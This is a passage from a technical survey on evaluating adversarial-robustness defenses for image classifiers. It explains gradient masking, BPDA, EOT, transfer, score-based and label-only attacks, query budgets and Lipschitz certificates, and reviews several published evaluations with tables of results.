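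For a threshold, a soft step is usually a better choice than the identity because it gives more weight to units that are close to switching. In the example, the sigmoid's slope is 2.5 for a unit at 0.48 but only 0.18 for a unit at 0.1, which the attacker can't push over the threshold. The identity would give both units a slope of 1. If one pixel drives both units and they affect the margin in opposite directions, this weighting can decide whether the attacker brightens or darkens the pixel. But if the step is too steep, the gradient vanishes again. With a gain of 1,000 instead of 10, the slope at 0.48 falls to 0.000002.

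For a layer that keeps only its largest activations, an attack needs to pass gradients through more units than the layer keeps, including those just below the cutoff. This helped in some of the attacks on the sparse front end. For k-WTA, Tramèr and colleagues leave finding a smooth approximation that works as an exercise. For a saturated sigmoid, the backward pass needs the same sigmoid with a lower gain, as in Brendel and Bethge's attack. For divisive normalization, the gradient can be replaced by one that treats the divisor as a constant, which removes the rotation that the divisor causes.

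### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding turns inputs into ones and zeros, so ordinary PGD has no gradient to follow through it. The defense's creators therefore designed LS-PGA, an attack that works on the discrete codes, and also used it for adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense with BPDA. If the code has l digits, digit k is 1 when the pixel value x exceeds k/l. For the backward pass, they replaced this jump with a ramp:

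min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

For x = 0.66 and ten digits, the ramps are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Their slope is 1 for the six digits that are on and 0 for the four that are off. The substitute is crude because its slope is 0 for the seventh digit, which would switch on next if the pixel got brighter. Using it on the forward pass would probably work much worse, because the network was trained on ones and would receive fractions such as 0.06 instead.

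The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 0.031.

| Training | LS-PGA | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with LS-PGA | 80% | 30% |

Even at half the budget, BPDA reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 1%, so the encoding by itself had added no measurable robustness. The adversarially trained version scored below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to LS-PGA being too weak an attack to train against, the same problem that PGD had with k-WTA. The original evaluation had contained a warning sign, since examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA, with full access to the defense, reduced it only to 80%.

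### When BPDA fails

A BPDA attack may fail because there is no adversarial example within the budget, or because the substitute's gradient points in the wrong direction. The second explanation becomes more likely the more the substitute differs from the layer it replaces.

Xiao and Zheng (2019), who had also worked on k-WTA, built a defense around this weakness in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*. Before classifying an image, their defense runs a PGD-like attack on it against a second network, with much larger changes than a real attacker may use. It then classifies the altered image. This built-in attack starts from a random point, so its result varies. They tried several versions of the second network and measured how far the average altered image was from the original, in the l-infinity norm. They then attacked the defense with BPDA, using the identity as the substitute.

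| Second network | Distance | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.005 | 81.8% | 30.6% |
| Trained for 5 epochs | 0.067 | 83.0% | 46.4% |
| Trained for 20 epochs | 0.136 | 82.7% | 62.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.272 | 82.9% | 80.5% |

Xiao and Zheng interpret the rising accuracy in the last column as increasing robustness. But the identity is also a worse approximation in each row than in the one above, so accuracy could rise even if the decision boundary never moved. They also replaced the non-differentiable operations inside the transformation with smooth ones. This attack worked when the transformation had only one or two steps but failed when it had more than about five, because the approximation errors accumulated. Its failure is therefore not evidence that adversarial examples are absent. A transfer attack reduced accuracy to 78.1%, slightly below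 the 80.2% under the best BPDA attack, which is a mild symptom of gradient masking.

For the same reason, *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) uses preprocessing whose output is deliberately far from its input. Its strongest version compresses the image, a step with no useful derivative, and then randomly stretches and squeezes parts of it. On 100 ImageNet images, accuracy was 58% under BPDA with averaged gradients, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen label for only 7% of images.

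Qiu and colleagues then tried an attack that ignored the compression and averaged gradients through the random distortion alone, testing each resulting image on the full defense. It succeeded on half the images within 59 rounds and on 90% after 10,000, by which point accuracy was down to 8%. The 58% result had therefore measured the quality of the substitute. Qiu and colleagues call the stronger attack impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on an attacker's computing time, since a slower attack doesn't make a model more robust.

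An attack can also succeed with a poor approximation. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, deletes random pixels and then tries to reconstruct the image. They found that the reconstruction barely worked on CIFAR-10 images, and its output was roughly the image with the pixels still missing. Using the identity as the substitute still reduced accuracy to 35%, and averaging over 40 random deletions reduced it to 15%. The attack became slightly weaker when they used the identity only for the reconstruction and the true derivative for the deletion. They could not reduce the classifier's accuracy below 10% even without the preprocessing, so training on damaged images had probably made it a little more robust.

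### Averaging over a model's random choices

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with a network's random choices by estimating the gradient of the average loss:

∇ₓE[L_r(x, y)] = E[∇ₓL_r(x, y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓL_rᵢ(x, y), with the sum over n independent draws.

Here r stands for the random choices in one run. The attacker draws r again at every step. One ICLR defense randomly resized and padded each image, and its creators attacked it using a small fixed set of sizes and positions. The attack overfit to that set, and the defense kept 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by using fresh draws.

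The attacker must average gradients rather than finished perturbations. Mixup inference, a defense that blends each image with randomly chosen others, kept about 57% accuracy when its creators averaged the results of several separate PGD attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead passed the gradient through the blending at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% the network scored without the defense.

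The error of the average shrinks slowly. If single gradients typically differ from their mean by a distance S, an average of n independent gradients typically differs from it by S/√n. To halve the error, the attacker needs four times as many draws. In an image with many pixels, the cosine of the angle between the averaged gradient and the true mean, ḡ, is roughly

1/√(1 + S²/(n‖ḡ‖²)).

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The next table assumes that the noise is ten times as large as the mean gradient.

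| Draws | Error relative to ‖ḡ‖ | Cosine with the true mean | Cosine between two independent averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The attacker doesn't know the true mean but can measure the last column by comparing two averages from separate draws. If the averages point in very different directions, more draws will probably help. A few draws per step can still be enough, because errors partly cancel over many steps. The decisive check is therefore to keep doubling the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.

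Even then, the attack may be weak because the individual gradients are misleading or zero, which averaging can't fix. Xiao and Zheng found that, at their preferred setting, accuracy stayed high however many draws they used. This rules out sampling error as the obstacle, but not misleading or zero gradients.

Standard tools average gradients over few random draws. For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein use 20 per step in AutoAttack. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) ran AutoAttack with 10 draws and found it much weaker than an EOT attack designed for the defense. One reason is that AutoAttack usually stops at the first wrong answer, but a randomized model may classify the same input correctly on the next run.

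### Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning is a random counterpart of k-WTA. Each unit's chance of being dropped depends on the size of its activation, and the network scales up the remaining units. The original evaluation used only single-step attacks, each based on one random draw.

Athalye and colleagues added up ten gradients at each step. They also had to stop the scaling from dividing by numbers close to zero, which had made some gradients explode. On CIFAR-10, accuracy then fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. To rule out lucky wrong answers, they also counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong all ten times it was tested. Under this stricter test, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

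EOT isn't exact for this defense because, as with random winners, the averaged gradient leaves out how changing the image alters each unit's chance of surviving. The attack succeeded anyway, so an incomplete gradient can be enough, but a failed attack on such a network would be hard to interpret.

### Neural noise in VOneNet

VOneNet's first stage has fixed filters modelled on cells in the primary visual cortex, followed by random noise. As in real neurons, the variance of the noise equals the size of the response. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, put this stage in front of standard ImageNet networks. They attacked the whole model with PGD, averaging ten gradients at each step.

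A ResNet50's average accuracy under attacks in three norms was 16.4% without the new stage and 51.1% with it. An adversarially trained ResNet50 averaged 52.3%, but its accuracy on clean images was 62.4%, compared with VOneNet's 71.7%. The l-infinity budgets were very small, at most 1/255, which is a single brightness level.

Most of the gain depended on the noise. A version that Dapello and colleagues trained and tested without noise scored 30.6 points lower, about 4 points above the ordinary ResNet50. The noise could have helped either by disrupting the attack or by changing what the later layers learned. To separate these effects, they trained a network with noise, then switched the noise off both during the attack and when classifying the attacked images. More than half of the 34.7-point gain remained. Without noise, the gradient is the same on every run, so noisy gradients can't explain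 this part of the gain. The remaining gain is good evidence that training with noise moved the decision boundary, though only at these small budgets.

The rest of the gain is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell to zero at large budgets and fell further with more PGD steps, which shows that the gradients were useful, but neither result shows that ten draws were enough.

Later work suggests that the biological details of the noise matter little. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) replaced the biologically based noise with Gaussian noise, and the network was only marginally less robust under 64 steps of PGD with eight draws per step. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested VOneNet-style models at the much larger budget of 8/255 and describes their robustness as slight but genuine, and much lower than an adversarially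 trained network's. One version scored 58.66% on clean images, 9.47% under 20 steps of PGD and 27.57% under AutoAttack. As with DSGN, the higher accuracy under AutoAttack suggests that this attack works poorly on random models.

### Averaging the wrong loss

EOT can estimate the gradient of the average loss accurately and still fail, because a higher average loss doesn't always mean more wrong answers. Suppose a randomized network has two classes and an attacker can choose perturbation A or B. Perturbation A gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on every run, so the network is always wrong. Perturbation B gives it a probability of 0.99 on 80% of runs and one in a million on the other 20%. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.92 for A and 2.77 for B, so an attacker who maximizes it chooses B, which fools the network on only 20% of runs. An attacker who minimizes the average probability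 of the correct class would choose A.

Tramèr and colleagues ran into a related problem with a defense that tries to detect adversarial examples. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the predicted class loses too much of its lead over another class. The defense's creators attacked it using PGD and EOT, with little success. PGD on the cross-entropy gives the wrong class an unusually large lead, and noise then reduces that lead by an unusually large amount. EOT's averaging makes the wrong class more resistant to noise but leaves its lead unusually large.

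Tramèr and colleagues changed the loss so that the attack copied the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The defense then detected only 17% of adversarial examples, even without averaging. When they averaged the new loss over the noise, the defense detected none.

### Comparing slopes with finite differences

A common check for masked gradients is to compare the computed gradient with measured changes in the loss. Choose a direction v of length 1 and a small step η. If the gradient is correct and the loss is smooth over that step, then

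v · ∇ₓL(x) ≈ [L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η.

The left side is the directional derivative, the slope along v computed from the gradient. The right side is a finite difference. If the two sides differ greatly, the cause may be a programming error, a rounding problem or a poor BPDA substitute.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used this check to argue that their defense, *DRIFT*, doesn't mask gradients. DRIFT places four small convolutional filters in front of a trained ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each run. Training encourages the gradients through different filters to point in different directions, so that averaging them gives an attacker a confused signal.

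The gradient's median length was 1.67 for a vision transformer. Guesmi and Shafique compared slopes along ten random directions per image, with steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The median disagreement was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they interpret as a sign that the gradients are informative.

But the slopes were about as small as the disagreement. A standard image, 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, has 150,528 values. A random direction in a space that large is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the typical slope along it is only 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. A gradient of zero would have produced about as much disagreement. Comparing slopes along the gradient itself, where the expected value is 1.67, would have been a far more sensitive test.

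Even perfect agreement would show only that the gradient is correct close to the image. At the l-infinity budget of 4/255, a perturbation of such an image can have an l2 length of about 6.1, roughly 600 times the largest step in the check. In the three-unit k-WTA layer at x = 0.499, the margin's computed slope is +1, and a finite difference with a step of 0.0005 also gives +1. With a step of 0.01, the finite difference is about −101, because it includes the jump at 0.5. An attacker who follows the computed gradient therefore moves in the wrong direction, even though the gradient passes the check at the smaller step.

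Under EOT, DRIFT's accuracy on the vision transformer at 4/255 was 57.6% with 5 draws per step, 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, yet Guesmi and Shafique used 5 for their main results. They also tried BPDA, with the identity in place of the filters on the backward pass, which left 64.2% accuracy. The filters are differentiable, so this substitution only weakened the attack.

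An attacker doesn't need to sample, because there are only four filters. Averaging the gradients through all four gives the exact mean with less computation than five random draws, which on average miss one filter altogether. Some of DRIFT's robustness may be real, because a single perturbation has to fool several filters, but we can't measure how much from the main results, which are too high.

The fact that DRIFT is differentiable throughout does not rule out gradient masking either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* found strong masking in differentiable networks with a similar design, a convolutional front end with a skip connection that adds the front end's input to its output. Gradient-free attacks could still break a single model of this kind, but they failed when several models were combined at random.

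## Transfer attacks and attacks that only query the model

BPDA and EOT repair the suspect network's gradient. An attacker can also work without it, either by computing the gradient of another model or by running the suspect network on many images and using only its outputs. These black-box attacks are useful even to an attacker who has the weights, because masking the gradient can't stop an attack that never computes it. But they have their own weaknesses, so their failure is also hard to interpret.

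### Transfer from another model

In a transfer attack, as in the k-WTA tests, the attacker runs PGD on a source model and tests the resulting images on the target. The source may be an independent network or an imitation of the target. As long as it doesn't contain the layer that causes gradient masking in the target, the masking can't disturb the PGD steps.

Transfer attacks are limited because an image that fools the source model may not fool the target. Tramèr and colleagues point out that transfer often needs a significantly larger perturbation than a white-box attack. From the low success rates of transfer attacks, they conclude that transfer typically can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. For example, if a defense is reported to have 40% robust accuracy but actually has zero, a typical transfer attack still leaves more than half the images correctly classified,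 which makes the false figure look conservative.

More computing time doesn't make a transfer attack reliable, because even a perfect attack on the source model might not fool the target, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). One of their examples is a denoiser, a network that cleans each image before an ordinary classifier labels it. It had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers didn't know about it. On ImageNet, at an l-infinity budget of 2/255, it kept 75% accuracy against adversarial examples made by attacking the classifier alone. Because the denoiser is differentiable, they could run PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%.

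Tramèr and colleagues say that transfer attacks can be strong when the attacker can turn the target into a nearly identical model that is easier to attack. For a suspect layer, the attacker copies the target with all its weights and removes or smooths that layer. In the earlier two-pixel example of divisive normalization, PGD on the plain margin finds the adversarial example at (1.4, 1.6) that PGD on the divided margin missed. Brendel and Bethge's lower-gain model was a smoothed copy of this kind. For k-WTA, Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying a version with more active units, whose outputs fluctuate less.

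This approach failed with the denoiser. The source was again the target with one component removed, but that component had learned to undo adversarial perturbations. A copy is a good source only if it mostly agrees with the target on perturbed images as well as clean ones. An attacker can check this by comparing the labels the two assign. If they often disagree, BPDA is the better choice because it runs the target itself at every step.

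### Estimating a gradient from scores

A score-based attack uses the target's logits or probabilities. The simplest version raises and lowers one pixel value at a time and measures the effect. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, this takes two queries per input value, or 6,144 for a single gradient on a CIFAR-10 image. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the values at once and gets a rough estimate from only two queries. Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack that repeats four steps:

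1. Draw a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random.
2. Query the network at x + cv and x − cv, where c is a small step, and compute the logit margin m at both points.
3. Multiply v by [m(x + cv) − m(x − cv)] / 2c.
4. Average the results over n draws, move the image against this average, and project it back into the budget.

Each draw mixes one pixel's effect with those of all the others, but the other effects have random signs and cancel over many draws. If the margin is smooth and the image has D values, the cosine similarity between the average and the true gradient is roughly √(n/(n + D)) after n draws. On CIFAR-10, this is about 0.85 for 8,192 draws and 0.07 for 16.

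SPSA compares points a finite distance apart, so its gradient estimate includes any jumps between them. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a network that rounds its logits to a very fine grid. Its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, but a finite difference across several grid steps still gives the attack a useful direction. SPSA also helps against preprocessing with no useful derivative for the same reason. With JPEG compression, an ImageNet classifier kept 15% accuracy under a transfer attack and 0% under SPSA. PixelDefend, whose long computation makes gradients vanish, kept 75% on CIFAR-10 under transferred FGSM examples and 10% under SPSA.

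The step c has to be large enough, because with a tiny c SPSA estimates the same misleading gradient that backpropagation computes, including any rotation from a varying divisor. Saturation can require an even larger step. For the earlier unit σ(100(x − 0.5)) at x = 0.7 in 32-bit arithmetic, c = 0.03 gives a difference of zero because the output rounds to 1 at both points. With c = 0.1, the difference is about 0.00005. The attacker should also use logits where possible, because a saturated softmax can make the cross-entropy loss exactly zero at every query.

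### Searching without a gradient

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoid estimating a gradient at all. Under an l-infinity budget, their attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and randomly raise or lower each stripe's colour values by the full ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, randomly set all the square's pixels to ε above or ε below their original values.
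3. Query the network, and keep the change only if the logit margin falls.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the queries run out.

The attack only checks which of two margins is smaller, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect unless rounding makes the margins equal. Its moves are large enough to escape places where PGD gets stuck. In the divisive example, PGD ended at (4.6, 1.6). Moving the first value to the other end of its range gives (1.4, 1.6), which changes the label. The search would still fail in a wide, perfectly flat region, because no candidate would lower the margin.

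### Walking along the boundary

Label-only attacks use only the predicted class. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the target model doesn't assign to the original image's class, such as a picture of another class. It proposes small random moves, partly sideways and partly towards the original image, and keeps a move only if the label is still wrong. It adjusts its step size as it runs. On standard vision tasks, the final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient attacks.

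HopSkipJump, from 2019, uses the labels more systematically:

1. Search the line between the original image and the current wrong one, halving the interval each time, to find where the label changes.
2. Query many random points around that place. Add up their offsets, counting an offset as positive if the label is wrong and negative if it is right. The sum points roughly straight across the boundary.
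3. Step in that direction, into the region of wrong labels, and return to the first step.

If two networks give every image the same label, a label-only attack with the same random draws follows the same path on both. Pure gradient rescaling therefore can't affect the attack, even if the factor varies between images or saturates the softmax. This makes a label-only attack the cleanest check for rescaling, especially if the attacker can run it on the network with and without the suspect layer. The attack can still fail if the decision boundary is jagged, as probably happened with the sparse front end, or if the network is random and its labels change between runs.

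### Comparing black-box and white-box results

A network's accuracy under either a white-box or a black-box attack is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy at the same budget. If both attacks are run, the true robust accuracy is at most the lower of the two results.

If B is below W, the white-box attack missed adversarial examples on at least a share W − B of the images. Too few steps or a programming error could explain this, but if the white-box attack was properly tuned, the gap reveals gradient masking. If B is above W, we learn nothing new about A. We'd expect that result from a network with unmasked gradients, but also from a masked network tested with a weak black-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one among the signs of masking, but warn that some masked networks may show none of their signs.

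Andriushchenko and colleagues showed how much the choice of black-box attack matters by running several attacks on two MNIST defenses with masked gradients. The first is a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on l-infinity perturbations, attacked here with an l2 budget of 2.5. The second uses logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits during training, and is attacked with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. The table gives accuracy under each attack. SignHunter, Bandits and SimBA are other score-based attacks.

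| Attack | Adversarially trained | Logit squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| PGD, many starts | 36.0% (100 starts) | 5.0% (10,000 starts) |
| SignHunter | 94.9% | 65.7% |
| SimBA | 75.8% | not tested |
| Bandits | 32.4% | 37.3% |
| Square | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Comparing single-start PGD with SimBA or SignHunter on the first network would have revealed no sign of masking. But the results with Square show that PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 66.8 percentage points. SignHunter did badly because it tries only the corners of a small cube inside the l2 budget, a limitation unrelated to the network.

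Comparing attacks image by image is more informative than comparing overall accuracy. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, both leave 50% accuracy, but the true robust accuracy is zero. Uesato and colleagues compared attacks this way on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which scored 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

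A black-box attack that fails to beat PGD is stronger evidence against gradient masking if it would probably have succeeded against a masked network. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran 40 steps of SPSA with a batch size of 8,192 against another adversarially trained network. Accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, and the two attacks reached similar margins on most images. An attack this thorough should have exposed severe masking, so its failure to beat PGD is some evidence that the network had none.

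### Query budgets

Black-box attacks need many queries, and stopping one too early can make a network look robust. The risk is greatest for label-only attacks, which start far from the original image. Suppose a Boundary Attack starts at an l2 distance of 20 and each accepted move shortens the distance by 1%. After 200 accepted moves the distance is still about 2.7, and it takes 367 to reach 0.5. If the attack accepts one proposal in ten, that means about 3,700 queries. Stopping at 2,000 queries would give a distance of about 2.7 for an image whose nearest adversarial example is at most 0.5 away. Tramèr and colleagues observe that label-only attacks can perform as well as gradient attacks when run to convergence.

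A common limit for score-based attacks is 10,000 queries per image, which is generous for ordinary networks. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, Square fooled an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 on every image the network had classified correctly, using 73 queries on average. An attack on a network with a jagged loss may need far more. PixelDefend is also slow to run, so Uesato and colleagues caution that a longer attack might find more adversarial examples.

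An evaluator can plot accuracy against the number of queries and keep querying until the curve flattens. The curve may flatten only because the search is stuck, so it helps to run the same attack, with the same query limit, on a similar network without the suspect layer. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended network is not evidence of robustness.

### Kernel machines under SPSA

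Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, applied SPSA as a check for masking in November 2026. A kernel machine classifies an image by its similarity to each training image, using the scores

f(x) = Σ α_i K(x, x_i),

where K measures similarity and training sets the weights α_i. The Gaussian kernel falls off with the square of the distance between two images, and the Laplacian kernel with the distance itself. Yadav and colleagues found that kernel machines mostly lost accuracy more slowly under attack than ordinarily trained neural networks did.

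SPSA was weaker than PGD against every type of model except a classifier that approximates the Laplacian kernel with random features. Each feature is a fixed function of a random weighted sum of the pixels. The table shows some of the results, including those for a support vector machine (SVM), a type of kernel machine. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Model and dataset | Budget | PGD | SPSA |
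|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM, KMNIST | 8/255 | 82.99% | 90.10% |
| Gaussian SVM, KMNIST | 32/255 | 13.68% | 71.08% |
| Gaussian random features, Fashion-MNIST | 8/255 | 42.91% | 49.19% |
| Laplacian random features, KMNIST | 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| Laplacian random features, KMNIST | 32/255 | 75.82% | 8.08% |

The Laplacian random features clearly mask gradients. PGD overestimated their robust accuracy by at least 54 points at 8/255, and the true figure may be well below 30%. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the random weights, a few of which are enormous because they come from a heavy-tailed distribution. A feature with enormous weights changes quickly as the image changes, so its gradient would be accurate only in a tiny region.

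They also conclude that the other models don't mask gradients, but SPSA was too weak to show this. It averaged only 16 draws per attack step, or 32 for one type of model. With 784 pixels, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.14 or 0.20. The finite-difference step c was at most 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, so SPSA could also have found no change in the loss on a wide plateau. PGD and SPSA both used the cross-entropy loss, so a saturated softmax would have hindered them both.

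The table shows that SPSA was a weak attack. On at least 57% of the Gaussian SVM's images, PGD found an adversarial example at 32/255 and SPSA did not, so SPSA was unlikely to find the ones that PGD missed. Yadav and colleagues also argue that kernel machines should have smooth losses, which suit gradient attacks. For the Gaussian kernel, this argument is a better reason than the SPSA results to doubt that masking is severe.

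### A spiking object detector

Kang and Baek (*Fluently Lying*, April 2026) drew a similar conclusion from failed transfer attacks. They studied EMS-YOLO, a spiking network that draws labelled boxes around the objects in an image. Each unit in a spiking network builds up an internal value, the membrane potential, and sends a spike when this value passes a threshold. A spike is all or nothing, so its true derivative is useless, and training uses a smooth substitute on the backward pass, as BPDA does.

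Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced EMS-YOLO's mean average precision, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, from 0.528 to 0.042, but 71% of the detections remained, nearly all of them wrong. Kang and Baek measure this pattern with an index equal to the percentage of accuracy lost minus the percentage of detections lost. PGD scored 92.0 − 29.0 = 63.0. Kang and Baek call transfer "inert". Perturbations made on other detectors scored −13 or lower on EMS-YOLO, and those made on EMS-YOLO scored about zero on other detectors.

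The index can't establish that, because it is a difference. An attack that removes every detection scores about zero, as does one that has no effect. White-box PGD scored only −3.7 on an ordinary detector, YOLOv3-tiny, while removing 99.6% of its detections. A score of −13 also means that EMS-YOLO lost at least 13% of its detections, unless the perturbation improved its accuracy. The transfer attack evidently didn't reproduce the unusual pattern, but the index doesn't show how much damage the attack did.

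Kang and Baek offer three reasons to believe that EMS-YOLO's gradients are informative:

- White-box attacks worked and transfer didn't, the opposite of the usual symptom of masking. But transfer between different detectors is weak, so its failure would be unsurprising with or without masking.
- Adding a term to the attack that disturbs the membrane potentials increased the loss of accuracy from 92.0% to 94.4% on EMS-YOLO, and had almost no effect on three other spiking detectors. The gain is about 0.013 in precision, while the clean precision varied by up to 0.03 between runs.
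- More PGD steps removed more detections. This is the best of the three, because the attack's loss was the total confidence of all detections, and following the gradient did lower it.

The collapse in precision is stronger evidence than any of these, since PGD could hardly have found such damaging perturbations with useless gradients. But the gradients may be reliable only over short distances. PGD removed fewer detections as its budget grew, from 75.4% at 2/255 to 72.2% at 4/255 and 29.0% at 8/255. Its step size was a quarter of the budget, so the larger steps may have overshot the region where the gradient was accurate. A version with 100 steps and an adaptive step size removed 89.0% at 8/255.

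The unusual pattern therefore depends partly on stopping the attack early. It may also reflect the choice of loss, which rewards low confidence but not wrong boxes. Gradient masking matters more at 2/255, where the detector kept about 41% of its accuracy and PGD may have missed stronger perturbations. A score-based attack at that budget would be a much better test than transfer, but Kang and Baek leave query attacks to future work.

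## Boundary distance and Lipschitz estimates

An attack can only give an upper bound on the distance from an image to the decision boundary. If an attacker finds a perturbation of size 0.5 that changes the label, the distance is at most 0.5. Showing that the distance is at least 0.2 requires a proof that no perturbation smaller than 0.2 changes the label. A lower bound with such a proof is called a certificate.

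The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right and for which a proof covers the full perturbation budget. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats this range as an interval to narrow. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network that had 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 65.08%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about 3 points.

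The interval can also be very wide. An adversarially trained network of the same design kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. This network may well be the more robust of the two. Low certified accuracy can mean that the boundary is close, or only that the proof is too hard for the verifier.

### Shortening a successful perturbation

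PGD with a fixed budget only tests whether it can change the label within that budget. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the right balance between perturbation size and success, while Croce and Hein's boundary attack repeatedly steps to the estimated boundary. An evaluator can also repeat PGD at different budgets, trying 4/255 if it succeeds at 8/255, then 6/255 if it fails at 4/255.

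An attacker can then shorten any successful perturbation δ by binary search along the line segment from x to x + δ, a method HopSkipJump also uses. Ten tests locate a label change to within a thousandth of δ's length.

Bisection finds a place where the label changes, but not always the first one. Suppose the label is wrong for t between 0.2 and 0.3 and again above 0.7. The midpoint, 0.5, has the correct label, so bisection discards the lower half and ends at 0.7. Both 0.2 and 0.7 give valid upper bounds on the boundary distance, but 0.2 is much tighter. Testing many evenly spaced points first is safer for a network with a jagged boundary, such as k-WTA.

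If a network is randomized, a single wrong label doesn't show that an input has crossed the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defense based on a generative model gave even unaltered test images a wrong label on 5% to 10% of runs. For such a network, the boundary has to be defined by how often the label is wrong over many runs.

### Accuracy against budget

A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every image. The measured accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε, so these distances give a curve of accuracy against budget. Running PGD separately at each budget gives a similar curve.

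The true curve of accuracy against attack budget starts at the clean accuracy and never rises. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes, accuracy at this budget can be at most 10%.

The next table uses invented figures to show typical shapes.

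| l-infinity budget | Undefended network | Robust network | Masked network, measured with PGD | Masked network, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| 2/255 | 5% | 76% | 61% | 4% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 46% | 60% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 14% | 59% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 0% | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| 128/255 | 0% | 0% | 55% | 0% |

Real robustness moves the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget to the right, but the curve still falls to zero. With masked gradients, accuracy drops quickly as PGD succeeds on the images whose gradients still work, then levels off. The remaining images have zero gradients, so PGD leaves them unchanged however large the budget is.

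The generative defense's original evaluation had this symptom. Its accuracy stayed above zero at a budget of 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues did not plot accuracy against budget for k-WTA, and Tramèr and colleagues note that this made masking harder to spot. Xiao and colleagues also included attacks that minimize the l2 norm, although their evaluation used an l-infinity budget. Such attacks should leave much higher accuracy than PGD designed for that budget, but the results often differed by only a few points, so PGD was probably working poorly.

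A measured accuracy curve can fall to zero at large perturbation budgets and still overestimate robustness at smaller ones. The sparse front end's accuracy reached zero at large budgets, which rules out only the most severe gradient masking. At 8/255, its accuracy was still falling as the number of restarts grew.

### The Lipschitz certificate

Suppose that, within a distance R of an image x, the logit margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. L is then an upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant in that region. For any perturbation δ no larger than R,

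m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than m(x)/L. Therefore no perturbation smaller than

min(R, m(x)/L)

can change a correct prediction.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) gives a short proof for differentiable classifiers. By the mean value theorem, the change in the margin equals the dot product of δ and the margin's gradient at some point between x and x + δ. By Hölder's inequality, this product is at most ‖δ‖ times the gradient's dual norm. L can therefore be the largest dual norm of the gradient within R, whereas the earlier ratio of margin to gradient uses only the gradient at x. With more than two classes, the calculation is repeated for the correct class's margin over each wrong class, and the smallest result is the certificate.

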